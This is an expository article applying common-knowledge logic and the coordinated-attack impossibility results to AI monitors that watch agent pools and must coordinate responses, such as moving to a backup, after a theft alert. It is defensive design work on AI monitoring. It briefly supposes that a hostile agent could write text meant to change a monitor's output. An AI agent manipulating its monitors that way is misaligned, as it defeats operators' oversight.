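# Common Knowledge of Safety Alerts among AI Monitors and Agent Pools

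## What a group must know before it can act on a warning

In logic and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study this condition because some joint actions are safe only when it holds. It also matters to operators who run many AI agents at once and use monitors to watch them. A monitor is a program, often a language model itself, that raises an alert when it detects a danger. If only one monitor has seen the danger, the others have to learn of it, and some responses also require each monitor to know what the others have learned.

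An agent pool is a set of AI agents that run at the same time and share systems such as a database. Suppose five monitors, numbered 1 to 5, watch one pool. Each monitor watches a fifth of the agents and controls which copy of the database those agents use. Monitor 1 sees an agent log in with a stolen credential.

Monitor 1 can revoke the credential alone. The credential stops working whether or not monitors 2 to 5 have heard anything, and revoking it again has no further effect. Moving the whole pool to a backup system, however, requires all five monitors to act. If monitors 1, 2 and 3 move their agents and monitors 4 and 5 do not, three fifths of the agents write to the backup while the rest keep writing to the original. The two copies diverge, and the operator now has corrupted records as well as a theft. A partial move is worse than no move, so each monitor should move its agents only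 if it can count on the other four to move theirs.

### Mutual, common and distributed knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, set out a hierarchy of ways a group can know something. Here φ stands for the fact in question, "the credential is stolen", and Kᵢφ means "monitor i knows φ". Only true things count as known.

| Notation | Meaning | Example in the pool |
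|---|---|---|
| Dφ (distributed knowledge) | Someone who had all the members' information would know φ | Monitor 1 sees the credential in use, and monitor 2 has a record that its owner left last week |
| Sφ | At least one member knows φ | Monitor 1 has identified the theft |
| Eφ (mutual knowledge) | Every member knows φ | All five have received a true alert |
| E²φ | Everyone knows that everyone knows φ | Each monitor can also tell that the other four received it |
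| Cφ (common knowledge) | Eφ, E²φ, E³φ and so on all hold | All five saw the alert together, each in plain view of the rest |

Each row implies the rows above it. For five monitors, Eφ means K₁φ ∧ K₂φ ∧ K₃φ ∧ K₄φ ∧ K₅φ. Each further level applies E again, so Eᵏ⁺¹φ = E(Eᵏφ). Eφ contains 5 statements, E²φ 25 (K₁K₁φ, K₁K₂φ and so on) and E³φ 125.

Different responses need different levels of knowledge. Sφ (someone knows φ) is enough to revoke the credential. If each monitor could block the credential only for its own agents, a complete block would need Eφ (everyone knows φ). An action that all members must take at the same moment needs Cφ (φ is common knowledge), and Halpern and Moses proved that messages that may get lost cannot create it.

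Every member of a group can know a fact (E) without it being common knowledge (C). The two are easy to confuse because every member has the same fact in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may still think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud in front of the class, everyone knows that everyone knows. If five monitors each receive a private copy of an alert, they are in the same position as the students before anyone spoke.

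Distributed knowledge can come from the absence of a message. In an example from *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015), two mothers, Alice and Betty, have each told their daughter to call if she is at the playground without the other girl. Each girl is either at the playground or at the library, and the mothers do not know which. No call comes. Alice can conclude that if her daughter is at the playground, so is Betty's, and Betty can conclude the converse. Neither mother knows that the girls are together, but they would know it if they talked. If calls could fail, the mothers could conclude much less from silence. Similarly, a monitor that treats the absence of an alert as good news is relying on alerts getting through.

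*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies these operators to the way AI agents are connected. Unconnected agents can hold much distributed knowledge because each observes something different, but their mutual knowledge is limited to what they all received at the start. This follows from the definitions, and it means that adding monitors with separate views does not by itself increase what they all know.

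The idea of common knowledge is older than its use in computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in *Convention* (1969). The sociologist Morris Friedell had already treated it mathematically in a 1967 report, published in 1969, and the economist Robert Aumann defined it independently in 1976.

### What a public announcement adds

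The muddy children puzzle is the standard demonstration that telling people something they already know can change what they can do. In a group of children, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether any of them can prove that she is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time. They all say no to the first k − 1 questions, and at question k the muddy children say yes.

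If k = 1, the muddy child sees only clean foreheads, so the father must mean her. If k = 2, call the muddy children Alice and Bob. Each sees mud on the other and says no to the first question. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes. He said no, so she is muddy, and Bob reaches the same conclusion about himself. If k = 3, each muddy child reasons that if she were clean, the other two would say yes to the second question. When they say no, she concludes that she is muddy and says yes to the third.

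Whenever k is 2 or more, every child could see mud before the father spoke. Counting the possibilities for three children, all muddy, shows that his statement still matters. There are eight combinations of clean and muddy foreheads. The last column counts the combinations still possible to an outsider who hears everything but sees no foreheads.

| Event | Combinations it rules out | Combinations left |
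|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | none | 8 |
| The father's statement | the one with no muddy child | 7 |
| Everyone says no to the first question | the three with exactly one muddy child | 4 |
| Everyone says no to the second question | the three with exactly two muddy children | 1 |

Without the father's statement, a child who was the only muddy one would see two clean foreheads, could not rule out that all three were clean, and would say no. The children would therefore all say no to the first question in all eight combinations, so their answers rule out nothing. The same is true of every later round, and the children keep saying no for as long as the father keeps asking. Halpern and Moses prove this for any number of children.

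In the notation above, let m be "at least one child is muddy". With k = 2, Em holds before the father speaks, because everyone sees mud. E²m does not hold, because Alice considers it possible that she is clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. In general the children start with Eᵏ⁻¹m and need Eᵏm, and the father's announcement establishes Cm, which is stronger. *Common knowledge logic in a higher order proof assistant?* (2007) isolates the step that each round of answers repeats. If it is common knowledge that at least j children are muddy, and all the children know that the number is not exactly j, then it becomes common knowledge that at least j + 1 are muddy. The father's announcement supplies the first case, j = 1, without which the reasoning cannot start.

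If the father had told each child privately, without the others noticing, he would not have helped them at all. A monitoring system that sends five separate alerts does the same thing. Halpern and Moses caution that a designer cannot easily imitate a public announcement with messages between machines. They also mention that common knowledge can come from membership in a community. For example, the meaning of a red light is common knowledge among licensed drivers without anyone announcing it. Similarly, a designer can put information into every processor before it joins a computer system. A rule such as "after a theft alert, move to the backup" can be common knowledge among the monitors in this way, but the news that a theft happened today cannot, because nobody can install it in advance.

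The definition of C contains infinitely many statements, so no monitor can go through them one by one. Lewis argued that a single public event can give grounds for all of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction, the event must meet three conditions: everyone knows that it happened, anyone who knows that it happened can infer that everyone knows it, and anyone who knows that it happened can infer φ. Lewis also assumed that the members share background information and standards of reasoning, and know that they do. A designer who builds five monitors from five different language models would have to check that assumption.

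The announcement must also be true to create common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* discuss a version of the puzzle in which a cook tells messy diners that at least one of them has sauce on her face. In that version, the diners have only common belief unless the cook is telling the truth. A false alert that all five monitors receive in plain view of one another could therefore lead the whole pool to switch to the backup together when it didn't need to.

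### Runs, local states and the meaning of "knows"

Proofs about what a group can know need an exact meaning for "monitor 1 knows φ". *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) gives the usual model in a simple form. At each moment, every agent is in some local state, which encodes all the information available to it. The environment's state covers everything else that is relevant. A global state consists of the environment's state and all the local states. A run is one complete history of the system, with a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the system is the set of all possible runs. A point (r, t) is run r at time t.

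Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if it has the same local state at both. The agent knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point that it cannot distinguish from that one. In symbols, with rᵢ(t) for agent i's local state at (r, t):

Kᵢφ holds at (r, t) if φ holds at every (r′, t′) with r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t).

In an example with only monitors 1 and 2, both send only true alerts. At point X, monitor 1 has detected the theft and sent an alert, and monitor 2 has received it. Both monitors know about the theft, so Eφ holds at X. But monitor 1 has no reply yet, so its local state is the same as at a point Y where the network dropped the alert. At Y, monitor 2 has heard nothing, so its local state is the same as at a point Z where no theft took place. E²φ therefore fails at X, because monitor 1's uncertainty leads from X to Y and monitor 2's leads from Y to Z, where φ is false.

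The other operators can also be defined by steps of this kind. Eφ holds at a point if φ is true at every point one step away, Eᵏφ if φ is true at every point k steps away, and Cφ if φ is true at every point that can be reached in any finite number of steps. Dφ holds if φ is true at every point that no member of the group can distinguish from the present one. When Alice and Bob are both muddy, a step through Alice's uncertainty leads to "only Bob is muddy", and a step from there through Bob's uncertainty leads to "nobody is muddy". The father's announcement removes that last possibility from the model.

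"Knows" here describes information, and Halpern and Moses note that it ignores awareness and computing power. A language model with all the relevant log lines in its input counts as knowing whatever follows from them, even if it never draws the conclusion. A proof that monitors cannot know something therefore holds however capable the model is, but a proof that they can know something doesn't guarantee that an actual model will use the information it has.

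### How messages fail and what monitors can hold

Messages and memory determine local states, so failures of either limit what the pool can know. The literature on fault tolerance sorts these failures roughly as follows.

- A message disappears and the sender receives no notice. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) classes a missing reply as an omission failure.
- A message arrives late. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) distinguishes synchronous networks, where every message arrives within a fixed time, from asynchronous ones, where no upper limit exists. On an asynchronous network, monitor 1 cannot tell a slow monitor 2 from a dead one.
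- A monitor crashes. It may never restart, or restart in the state it had before, or restart with that state wiped, which *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* calls an amnesia crash. After an amnesia crash, a monitor that acknowledged an alert an hour ago may have no trace of it.
- A monitor sends false messages, perhaps different ones to different recipients. Computer scientists call such a member Byzantine.

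*The Computer System Trail* advises that private networks typically need to allow only for crashes. That seems insufficient for AI monitors, even on a company's own network, because monitors read text written by agents, and a hostile agent could write text meant to change a monitor's output. The failure model in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (van der Meyden, 2025) fits better because it covers corrupted local states as well as lost and corrupted messages.

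A monitor can lose knowledge of an alert even when the channels are perfect. A language model's local state consists of the text in its context window, which limits how much it can take in at once, plus any stored records it can consult. Halpern and Moses observe that an agent whose knowledge depends on its current state can forget, because if two different histories lead to the same state, the agent can no longer tell which happened. Suppose monitor 3 receives the alert at 03:00, but by 05:00 newer text has pushed it out of the window and there is no copy elsewhere. K₃φ no longer holds, so the pool has lost Eφ even though the network worked correctly.

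Storing every alert and every reply would prevent this. In what van der Meyden calls a full information protocol, agents keep every message they receive and send their complete state to all the others in each round. They then know everything they could have learned under any other protocol, but their states grow exponentially. If each of five monitors adds the other four's states to its own, its state grows fivefold per round and almost ten-million-fold in ten rounds. Agents can often compress these records, though in some cases the theoretically best protocols remain intractable. A practical alert store has to omit some information, and the choice of what to omit affects what the monitors can know about one another.

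A monitor may also be unable to use statements beyond some reasoning depth, even when its records support them. K₁K₂φ has depth two, and K₁K₂K₁φ has depth three. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) presents a logic for agents with this limit and applies it to the muddy children puzzle.

Fagin and colleagues cite a result by Fischer and Immerman that if every agent has only finitely many possible local states, C is equivalent to Eᵏ for some large enough k. In principle, then, agents with small memories do not need the whole infinite hierarchy. But k is so high that the agents cannot count up to it, and they cannot reach it on a channel that may lose messages.

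## Proofs that lossy messages cannot create common knowledge

The coordinated attack problem is whether two parties can arrange to act together when their messages may get lost. In computer scientist Jim Gray's 1978 version, two army divisions camp on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack simultaneously, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Even if the messenger gets through every time, neither general can ever be sure enough to attack.

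### The proof for two monitors

Suppose that only monitors 1 and 2 watch the pool, and that only monitor 1 can detect the stolen credential. A protocol is a rule that fixes what each monitor sends and when it moves its agents to the backup, given its local state. The operator wants a protocol with three properties:

- If either monitor moves its agents, the other does so at the same moment.
- If there has been no theft, neither monitor moves its agents.
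- In at least one run with a theft, both monitors do move their agents.

The network may drop any message without notifying the sender. In any run where no message arrives, monitor 2 has the same local state as it would if there had been no theft, so it doesn't move. Monitor 1 therefore must not move either.

The proof below follows Halpern and Moses, who adapt an argument from the late 1970s. Suppose that a protocol has all three properties, and that in some run both monitors move at 04:00 after n messages have arrived. Say that monitor 1 sent the last of these messages to monitor 2. Compare this run with a second one that is identical until that message arrives, but in which the network drops it and all later messages.

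1. Monitor 1 does not learn that its message went missing, and it receives nothing afterwards in either run. Its local state at 04:00 is the same in both, so it also moves in the second run.
2. By the first property, monitor 2 moves at 04:00 in the second run as well.
3. The monitors therefore move together in a run where at most n − 1 messages arrived.
4. Repeating these steps leads to a run where no message arrived and both monitors still move. This is impossible, so no such protocol exists.

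For example, suppose the monitors plan to act at 04:00 if an alert, an acknowledgement and an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement have all arrived.

| Run | Messages that arrive | Monitor that cannot tell this run from the one above |
|---|---|---|
| A | Alert, first and second acknowledgement | |
| B | Alert, first acknowledgement | Monitor 1 |
| C | Alert | Monitor 2 |
| D | None | Monitor 1 |
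| E (no theft) | None | Monitor 2 |

If the monitors move together in run A, monitor 1 also moves in run B, so monitor 2 has to move there too. The same reasoning applies from B to C, C to D, and D to E, so in run E the monitors move the whole pool although nothing has happened.

Reversing the default does not avoid the problem. Suppose the monitors pause their agents at 04:00 unless an all-clear arrives, and a partial pause is as harmful as a partial move. If no message arrives, both pause. The same argument, applied up the chain of runs instead of down it, then implies that both must pause at 04:00 whatever messages arrive, so the all-clear can never have any effect. A default pause can still help where a partial pause does no harm.

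### Why more acknowledgements do not help

Each acknowledgement removes one monitor's doubt but leaves the other with a new one. When monitor 1's alert arrives, monitor 2 knows about the theft. When monitor 2's acknowledgement arrives, monitor 1 knows that monitor 2 knows, but monitor 2 can't tell whether the acknowledgement got through. A second acknowledgement, from monitor 1, would confirm that it did, but monitor 1 wouldn't know whether this one had arrived.

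Each message that arrives adds at most one level of "knows that". With enough messages, the monitors can reach Eᵏφ for any finite k. Halpern and Moses point out that no finite level is enough for a coordinated attack, whereas a finite level is enough in the muddy children puzzle.

Sending the same alert many times doesn't change the result either. If a link drops each message independently with probability 1%, it drops all of ten copies with probability 10⁻²⁰. An operator may reasonably ignore a risk that small, but the proof requires only that the loss be possible. Halpern and Moses note that if losses follow suitable probabilities, it is easy to design a protocol in which, if one general attacks, the other is highly likely to attack too. Repeated alerts and acknowledgements can therefore make it rare for only part of the pool to move, but they cannot rule this out while the pool still responds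 to thefts.

Acknowledgements are still useful for decisions that a single monitor makes. For example, monitor 1 can stop resending the alert once it receives an acknowledgement.

### Why simultaneous action requires common knowledge

The proof above relies on counting messages, but a more general argument identifies what the monitors lack, however they communicate. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) starts from the knowledge of preconditions principle: if φ must be true whenever an agent performs some action, the agent must know φ whenever it does so.

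One of his examples is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. One day the machine loses its connection to the bank and refuses to pay Alice, who has plenty. The bank's rule mentions only the customer's balance, but a machine that paid without knowing the balance would sometimes pay a customer who had no money.

Suppose monitor 1 acts at some point without knowing φ. By the definition of knowledge, there is another point where it has the same local state and φ is false. Since its local state determines what it does, it acts there too, so φ is not a precondition of the action.

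This proof assumes that an agent's local state determines whether it acts. A language model that samples its output at random meets this assumption only if its local state includes the random draws. Halpern and Moses include such draws in an agent's history when they discuss randomised protocols, and say their results extend to such protocols.

For actions that must happen at the same moment, the principle applies over and over:

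1. Monitor 1 may move only if φ is true. Monitor 2 moves only when monitor 1 does, so φ is a precondition of both moves.
2. By the principle, monitor 1 must know φ when it moves, and monitor 2 must know φ when it moves.
3. The moves happen together, so both monitors must know φ whenever either of them moves. Eφ is now a precondition of both moves.
4. The same steps applied to Eφ give E²φ, then E³φ, and so on without end.

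The agents can therefore make the joint move only if they have common knowledge of φ. Moses applies this result to the firing squad problem, in which all agents must act simultaneously after any one of them receives a "go" message. The earliest they can act is when it becomes common knowledge that a "go" message has arrived. One of his examples is changing several copies of a database simultaneously, which is close to what the monitors have to do.

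Acting in a fixed order requires less than common knowledge. If monitor 2 may move only after monitor 1 has moved, and monitor 3 only after monitor 2, then monitor 3 must know that monitor 2 knew that monitor 1 knew φ. A message from monitor 1 to monitor 2 and another from monitor 2 to monitor 3 can establish this. But a fixed order only rules out moving too early. If the second message is lost, monitor 3 never moves and the pool stays split.

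### What the theorems assume about messages

The impossibility result holds for any group of two or more members and for any fact, as long as communication is "not guaranteed". Halpern and Moses use this phrase for systems that meet two conditions:

- At any moment in any run, it is possible that no message will arrive from then on.
- If a member receives nothing for some period, then for all it knows, nobody else received anything in that period either.

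The second condition would not hold on a network that reported every lost message to its sender, because silence would then be evidence that a message had arrived.

Under these conditions, messages do not affect what is common knowledge. For any run and any time t, a fact is common knowledge at t if and only if it is also common knowledge at t in a run with the same starting conditions and clock readings in which no message arrives before t.

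Facts can still become common knowledge without messages. If all members can see the same clock, at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Five monitors with a preinstalled rule could therefore move their agents to the backup together every Sunday at 05:00, but they could not move them together in response to a theft that only one monitor has seen.

Unlimited delay has the same effect as loss. If every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long, the proof still works with late messages in place of lost ones. The monitors cannot move together at 04:00 because the last message might have arrived after 04:00 instead of before it. Retrying each message until it arrives therefore does not make a joint move possible.

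### Imprecise timing

Even a limit on delivery time is not enough for common knowledge if the exact delivery time is uncertain. Suppose every alert from monitor 1 reaches monitor 2 either at once or after exactly 10 milliseconds, and both monitors know this. Monitor 1 sends an alert that doesn't state when it was sent.

Ten milliseconds after sending the alert, monitor 1 knows that monitor 2 has it. Monitor 2 cannot tell whether delivery was instant or took 10 milliseconds, so it must wait 10 milliseconds after receiving the alert to be sure that monitor 1 knows. Since monitor 2 may have received the alert 10 milliseconds after monitor 1 sent it, monitor 1 must wait 20 milliseconds in total to know that monitor 2 is sure.

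Each further level of "monitor 1 knows that monitor 2 knows" takes another 10 milliseconds. After one second the monitors have 100 such levels, but they never reach common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues note that they would never reach it even if the uncertainty were one nanosecond.

Halpern and Moses prove a general version for systems with "temporal imprecision". Roughly, for any run of such a system, there is another in which one member's whole history happens slightly later while another member's history is unchanged. They show that a system has this property if there is some uncertainty about when each member starts up and how long each message takes, even when delivery times have known limits.

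The proof works backwards in time. Let r be the first run, and let r′ be the run in which monitor 1's history happens δ later.

1. At time t, monitor 2 has the same history in r and r′, so it cannot tell which run it is in.
2. Monitor 1's history at time t in r′ is the same as its history at time t − δ in r, so it cannot tell those two points apart.
3. A fact that is common knowledge at one point is also common knowledge at any point that some member cannot distinguish from it. What is common knowledge at time t in r is therefore the same as at t − δ in r.
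4. Further steps of this kind lead back to time 0.

Common knowledge therefore cannot be gained or lost after the start when there is temporal imprecision. This applies to people too. The father's announcement to the muddy children creates common knowledge only if all the children take it in at exactly the same instant.

This result seems too strong, since people and computers coordinate all the time. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose a new definition that ties each agent's knowledge to an event in its own history, and these events may happen at different times. For instance, monitor 1 knows when it sends an alert that monitor 2 will know the content when it receives the alert, monitor 2 knows on receiving it that monitor 1 knew this on sending it, and so on. In one of their examples, a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver a note, and the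 content is still common knowledge in this sense between the sender at dispatch and the recipient at arrival.

The example assumes that pigeons always arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses note that even under their definition, common knowledge fails in the electronic mail game, a well-known model of coordination by unreliable messages. Their definition solves the timing problem but not the problem of lost messages. For monitors, loss matters more in practice, because acting a few milliseconds apart will often do little damage, while a monitor that never receives the alert may never act.

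### Allowing a time window

Many operators would accept a short gap between the two moves. Gonczarowski (2012), in *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System*, illustrates the options with a company that keeps customers' data on two servers. At first, the second server is a backup and must never be ahead of the main one, which restricts only the order of updates. Later both servers go live, and the company wants them to show each change simultaneously. This is impossible under realistic conditions, so the company asks instead that both show the change within 100 milliseconds of each other. Finally, to speed up one server, its engineers consider letting server 1 follow server 2 by up to 300 milliseconds, while server 2 must still follow server 1 within 100 milliseconds.

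Gonczarowski treats all of these as cases of one problem, in which the designer may set a minimum and a maximum time between each pair of actions. He derives an optimal protocol for messages with known limits on delivery time. For practical systems, he also gives a condition for whether a solution exists, based on the available channels and their worst-case delivery times. Without limits on delivery time, no protocol can guarantee that two actions will each meet a deadline set by the other.

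The last-message argument also applies when the monitors only have to act within a fixed time of each other. If monitor 2 must act within 100 milliseconds of monitor 1, the proof compares the original run with one in which the last message arrives after the 100 milliseconds are over. A longer window, such as an hour or a day, doesn't help, because the message could arrive even later.

The table shows when two monitors can be certain of responding together to something that only one of them has seen.

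| Messages | At the same moment | Within a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| May get lost | Impossible | Impossible |
| Always arrive, but with no time limit | Impossible | Impossible |
| Always arrive within a known limit, with imprecise timing | Impossible | Possible if the window is long enough |
| Always arrive within a known limit, and state their sending time on an exact shared clock | Possible | Possible |

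Removing the time window does not help either when messages may get lost. Halpern and Moses prove that if a protocol guarantees that whenever one general attacks, the other will eventually attack, then neither ever attacks. Epsilon-common knowledge, which corresponds to acting within a time window, and eventual common knowledge, which corresponds to acting without a deadline, are weaker than common knowledge but also require channels that guarantee delivery.

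### Broadcasts and shared clocks

The theorems leave two ways for news to become common knowledge. One is a broadcast that reaches every member at the same moment. *Common Knowledge in Interaction Structures* (Apt, Witzel and Zvesper, 2009) studies groups whose members can send true facts to fixed subgroups, where everyone in the subgroup receives a message simultaneously. It proves that a fact that only one member knows at first becomes common knowledge in a group if and only if somebody sends the fact to that whole group or to a larger group that contains it. No combination of messages to smaller groups has the same effect, even if members forward what they receive.

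The result covers facts and statements built from them without the word "not". Negative statements can be common knowledge without any message. Suppose monitors 1, 2 and 3 can communicate only through one channel, and all of them see everything on it. Before anyone posts an alert, it is common knowledge that monitor 1 has not told monitor 2 about a theft. As with the two mothers waiting for a call, this depends on the channel never failing.

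The other way is to combine a shared clock and a timestamped message with guaranteed delivery within a known time limit. Suppose monitor 1 sends the alert "theft detected, sent at 03:00:00", every alert arrives within two seconds, and both monitors read the same clock. At 03:00:02 the alert is common knowledge, because everyone knows that any alert sent at 03:00:00 has arrived by then. Both monitors can then act without any acknowledgement.

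Even when messages have known delivery limits, common knowledge can take longer to reach than mutual knowledge. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) gives an example in which two newspapers learn a secret through such messages. Both know the secret at time t + 3, and by t + 7 each also knows that the other knows it, but it becomes common knowledge only at t + 9.

The shared clock can be coarse. Gonczarowski and Moses describe two generals who want to attack at sundown and must each start preparing at least an hour earlier. Around noon, one of them learns that conditions will be good and sends an emissary, who always arrives within one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, but both can recognise sundown. The first prepares after sending the emissary, the second prepares after receiving him, and both attack at sundown. Similarly, monitors could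 treat an alert as an instruction to act at the next full hour, if every alert arrives well before then.

Real systems only approximate these conditions. If the monitors' clocks differ by up to 50 milliseconds, they move within 50 milliseconds of each other, which may be good enough. If alerts arrive within two seconds only 99.99% of the time, a joint move is no longer guaranteed, and about one alert in 10,000 could lead some of the pool to move without the rest. An operator should check how often alerts miss the delivery limit before relying on a timed move.

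### Whether a shared log counts as a broadcast

A shared log or dashboard seems to avoid sending messages, since monitor 1 posts the alert once and everyone can read it. Halpern and Moses mention a case that would justify this, in which processors share one memory and their knowledge consists of its contents. Anything one processor knows is then common knowledge.

Most monitors instead act on the copy of the log they last read, and a language model can use an entry only once it is in the context window. Each read is thus like a message from the log to the monitor that can fail or arrive late. Apt and colleagues make the similar point that, without limits on delivery time, sending a message to a whole group adds no more knowledge than sending it to each member separately.

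Applied to a log with dated entries, the theorems give different answers depending on how the monitors read it.

| How the monitors read the log | Does an alert become common knowledge? |
|---|---|
| All see each entry at the moment it appears | Yes, at once |
| Each reads it at least every 30 seconds on an exact shared clock, and no read ever fails | Yes, 30 seconds after the alert |
| As above, but the clocks differ slightly | No, but the monitors can all act within a short window |
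| A read can fail, or come arbitrarily late | No |

A log that records who has read each entry doesn't change the last row, because its read receipts are a form of acknowledgement. Monitor 1 would have to read that monitor 2 has read the alert, monitor 2 would have to read that monitor 1 has read that receipt, and so on.

An alert in a log stays available, unlike one sent as an ordinary message, so a monitor that misses it at 03:00 can still find it at 03:05. This makes it more likely that every monitor will eventually respond, but each monitor still doesn't know when the others will.

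The operator may also be able to avoid a joint move. If all agents reach the database through one gateway, a single change there redirects the whole pool, and only one monitor needs to know about the theft. But the pool then depends on the gateway and on that monitor being right.

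## Weaker shared knowledge and the protocols that reach it

Most responses to an alert do not need common knowledge. What the monitors must know about one another depends on how much harm follows if only some respond.

If monitor 1 revokes the stolen credential, nobody else has to do anything. Suppose the monitors must also switch their agents to a new encryption key. Agents with different keys cannot read each other's messages, but a temporary split does little damage as long as every monitor eventually switches. The move to the backup requires stricter timing. The monitors must all move within five seconds of one another if the operator can merge up to five seconds of conflicting records, and at the same moment if the operator cannot merge any. Van der Meyden mentions that releasing stock market information fairly and controlling an airplane's actuators also need simultaneous action.

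| Response to a theft that one monitor has seen | Timing | Knowledge needed | What messages must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credential | One monitor acts alone | That monitor knows | Nothing |
| Change the encryption key | If one acts, all eventually act | Eventual common knowledge | Always arrive, however late |
| Move to the backup, with some merging | All act within a time window | Epsilon-common knowledge | Always arrive within a known limit |
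| Move to the backup, with no merging | All act at once | Common knowledge | As above, with timestamps and an exact shared clock |

### Defining the weaker states

The definition of common knowledge as an endless list of statements has an equivalent that is easier to weaken. Halpern and Moses point out that the muddy children do not learn infinitely many facts one by one when their father speaks. They enter a situation in which every child knows two things: that somebody is muddy, and that they are all in this situation. Common knowledge of φ is therefore a solution X of the equation

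X ≡ E(φ ∧ X).

The equation has other solutions, including a statement that is always false. Cφ is the greatest solution, which means every other solution implies it. The procedure for finding it starts with all points of the system and removes those where some member doesn't know φ. It then removes every point where some member considers an already removed point possible, and repeats this step until there are no more points to remove. Cφ holds at the points that remain.

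Replacing E with a weaker version of "everyone knows" gives the weaker states:

| State | Version of "everyone knows φ" | Greatest solution of |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-common knowledge, C^ε φ | E^ε φ: each member knows φ at some time within an interval of length ε that includes the present | X ≡ E^ε(φ ∧ X) |
| Eventual common knowledge, C^◇ φ | E^◇ φ: each member knows φ at some time during the run | X ≡ E^◇(φ ∧ X) |
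| Timestamped common knowledge, C^T φ | E^T φ: each member knows φ when its own clock reads T | X ≡ E^T(φ ∧ X) |

Common knowledge implies epsilon-common knowledge for any ε, which in turn implies eventual common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues prove that if monitors always move within ε time units of one another, then whenever one moves, it is epsilon-common knowledge that a move is under way. They also prove that if each monitor moves exactly when it knows that φ is epsilon-common knowledge, they all move within ε time units of one another.

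Timestamped common knowledge suits monitors with imperfect clocks. The earlier alert, stamped 03:00:00, arrives within two seconds. If clocks differ by at most 0.1 seconds, each monitor can move its agents when its own clock reads 03:00:02.1, because by then every monitor has the alert. Halpern and Moses show that timestamped common knowledge at clock time T implies epsilon-common knowledge if clocks stay within ε of one another. If each clock is only guaranteed to read T at some time, timestamped common knowledge implies eventual common knowledge.

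When facts can change, the weaker states can hold for both a fact and its opposite. Within the same five seconds, every monitor might know at one time that the stolen credential is in use and at another time that it isn't, so E^ε holds for both claims. An alert should therefore state something that stays true, such as "an agent used a stolen credential at 03:00".

### Delay, loss and silence

On a broadcast channel that always works, the length of the window depends on how much delivery times vary. Suppose every alert takes between 2 and 2.1 seconds to reach each recipient. If the recipients move as soon as they receive it, they move within 0.1 seconds of one another. Monitor 1 has to wait two seconds after sending, or it will move well before the others. In a pool of two monitors, Monitor 1 can halve the largest possible gap by waiting 2.05 seconds instead. A long delay does not harm coordination,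 although it gives the thief more time.

If messages always arrive but can take arbitrarily long, the monitors can reach only eventual common knowledge. A monitor that receives the alert knows that every other monitor has received it or will receive it, which is enough for changing the encryption key.

If messages may get lost, even the key change cannot be guaranteed. The last-message argument also applies here, because a monitor that never receives the last message must still change keys eventually. The monitors would therefore have to change keys even without an alert.

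Halpern and Moses describe a run in which the generals exchange acknowledgements forever and every message arrives, yet eventual common knowledge never holds. The generals reach each finite level of knowledge at some time, but there is no time at which they have reached all of them.

There is an exception when the fact in question is that communication has failed. In another example from Halpern and Moses, two processors have exactly synchronised clocks and send each other "OK" at time 0. At every later time k, each sends another "OK" only if it has received all k earlier ones. If a message does not arrive in time, its recipient stops sending, and the other processor detects this one time unit later. The failure becomes epsilon-common knowledge, with ε equal to one time unit, even though the channel may lose any message.

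Monitors could use the same idea for a default pause. Each monitor sends "OK" to all the others once a second. If it detects a theft or misses an "OK", it pauses its agents and sends nothing more. The others then miss its next message and pause their own agents within a second.

This does not contradict the impossibility proofs, because the operator has given up the requirement that agents pause only if there is a theft. One lost "OK" pauses the whole pool. The messages must also continue for as long as the agents run. If the monitors agreed on a final "OK" and it got lost, its recipient would pause and the others would never find out. A crashed monitor makes the others pause too, but its own agents stop only if they need its permission to continue.

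The method suits responses that do little harm when unnecessary. An operator would not want to move the whole pool to a backup every time a message went missing.

### Retransmission and gossip

The impossibility of eventual coordination depends on the possibility that a link fails forever. Many real links lose messages but deliver one sooner or later if the sender keeps trying. Retransmission with acknowledgements makes use of this:

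1. Monitor 1 gives the alert an identification number, stores it and sends it to monitor 2.
2. Monitor 2 stores the alert and then sends an acknowledgement. If it already has an alert with that number, it only acknowledges it again.
3. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timer runs out, monitor 1 sends the alert again.
4. Monitor 1 stops when it receives an acknowledgement.

Monitor 2 must store the alert before acknowledging it. If it acknowledged first and crashed before storing the alert, monitor 1 would stop resending the alert even though monitor 2 had lost it. For a language model, storing the alert means saving it outside the context window.

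Monitor 1 may also crash after reaching only some of the others, so each monitor that receives the alert should start sending it to all the others before acting on it. As long as working monitors can keep retransmitting, every other working monitor eventually gets the alert.

In a large pool, this produces many messages. With gossip, each member that has the alert sends it at regular intervals to a few others, usually chosen at random. If every informed member tells one other per round, the number of informed members can at most double each round, so reaching 1,000 members takes at least ten rounds. Gossip can route around crashed members and broken links without a central coordinator.

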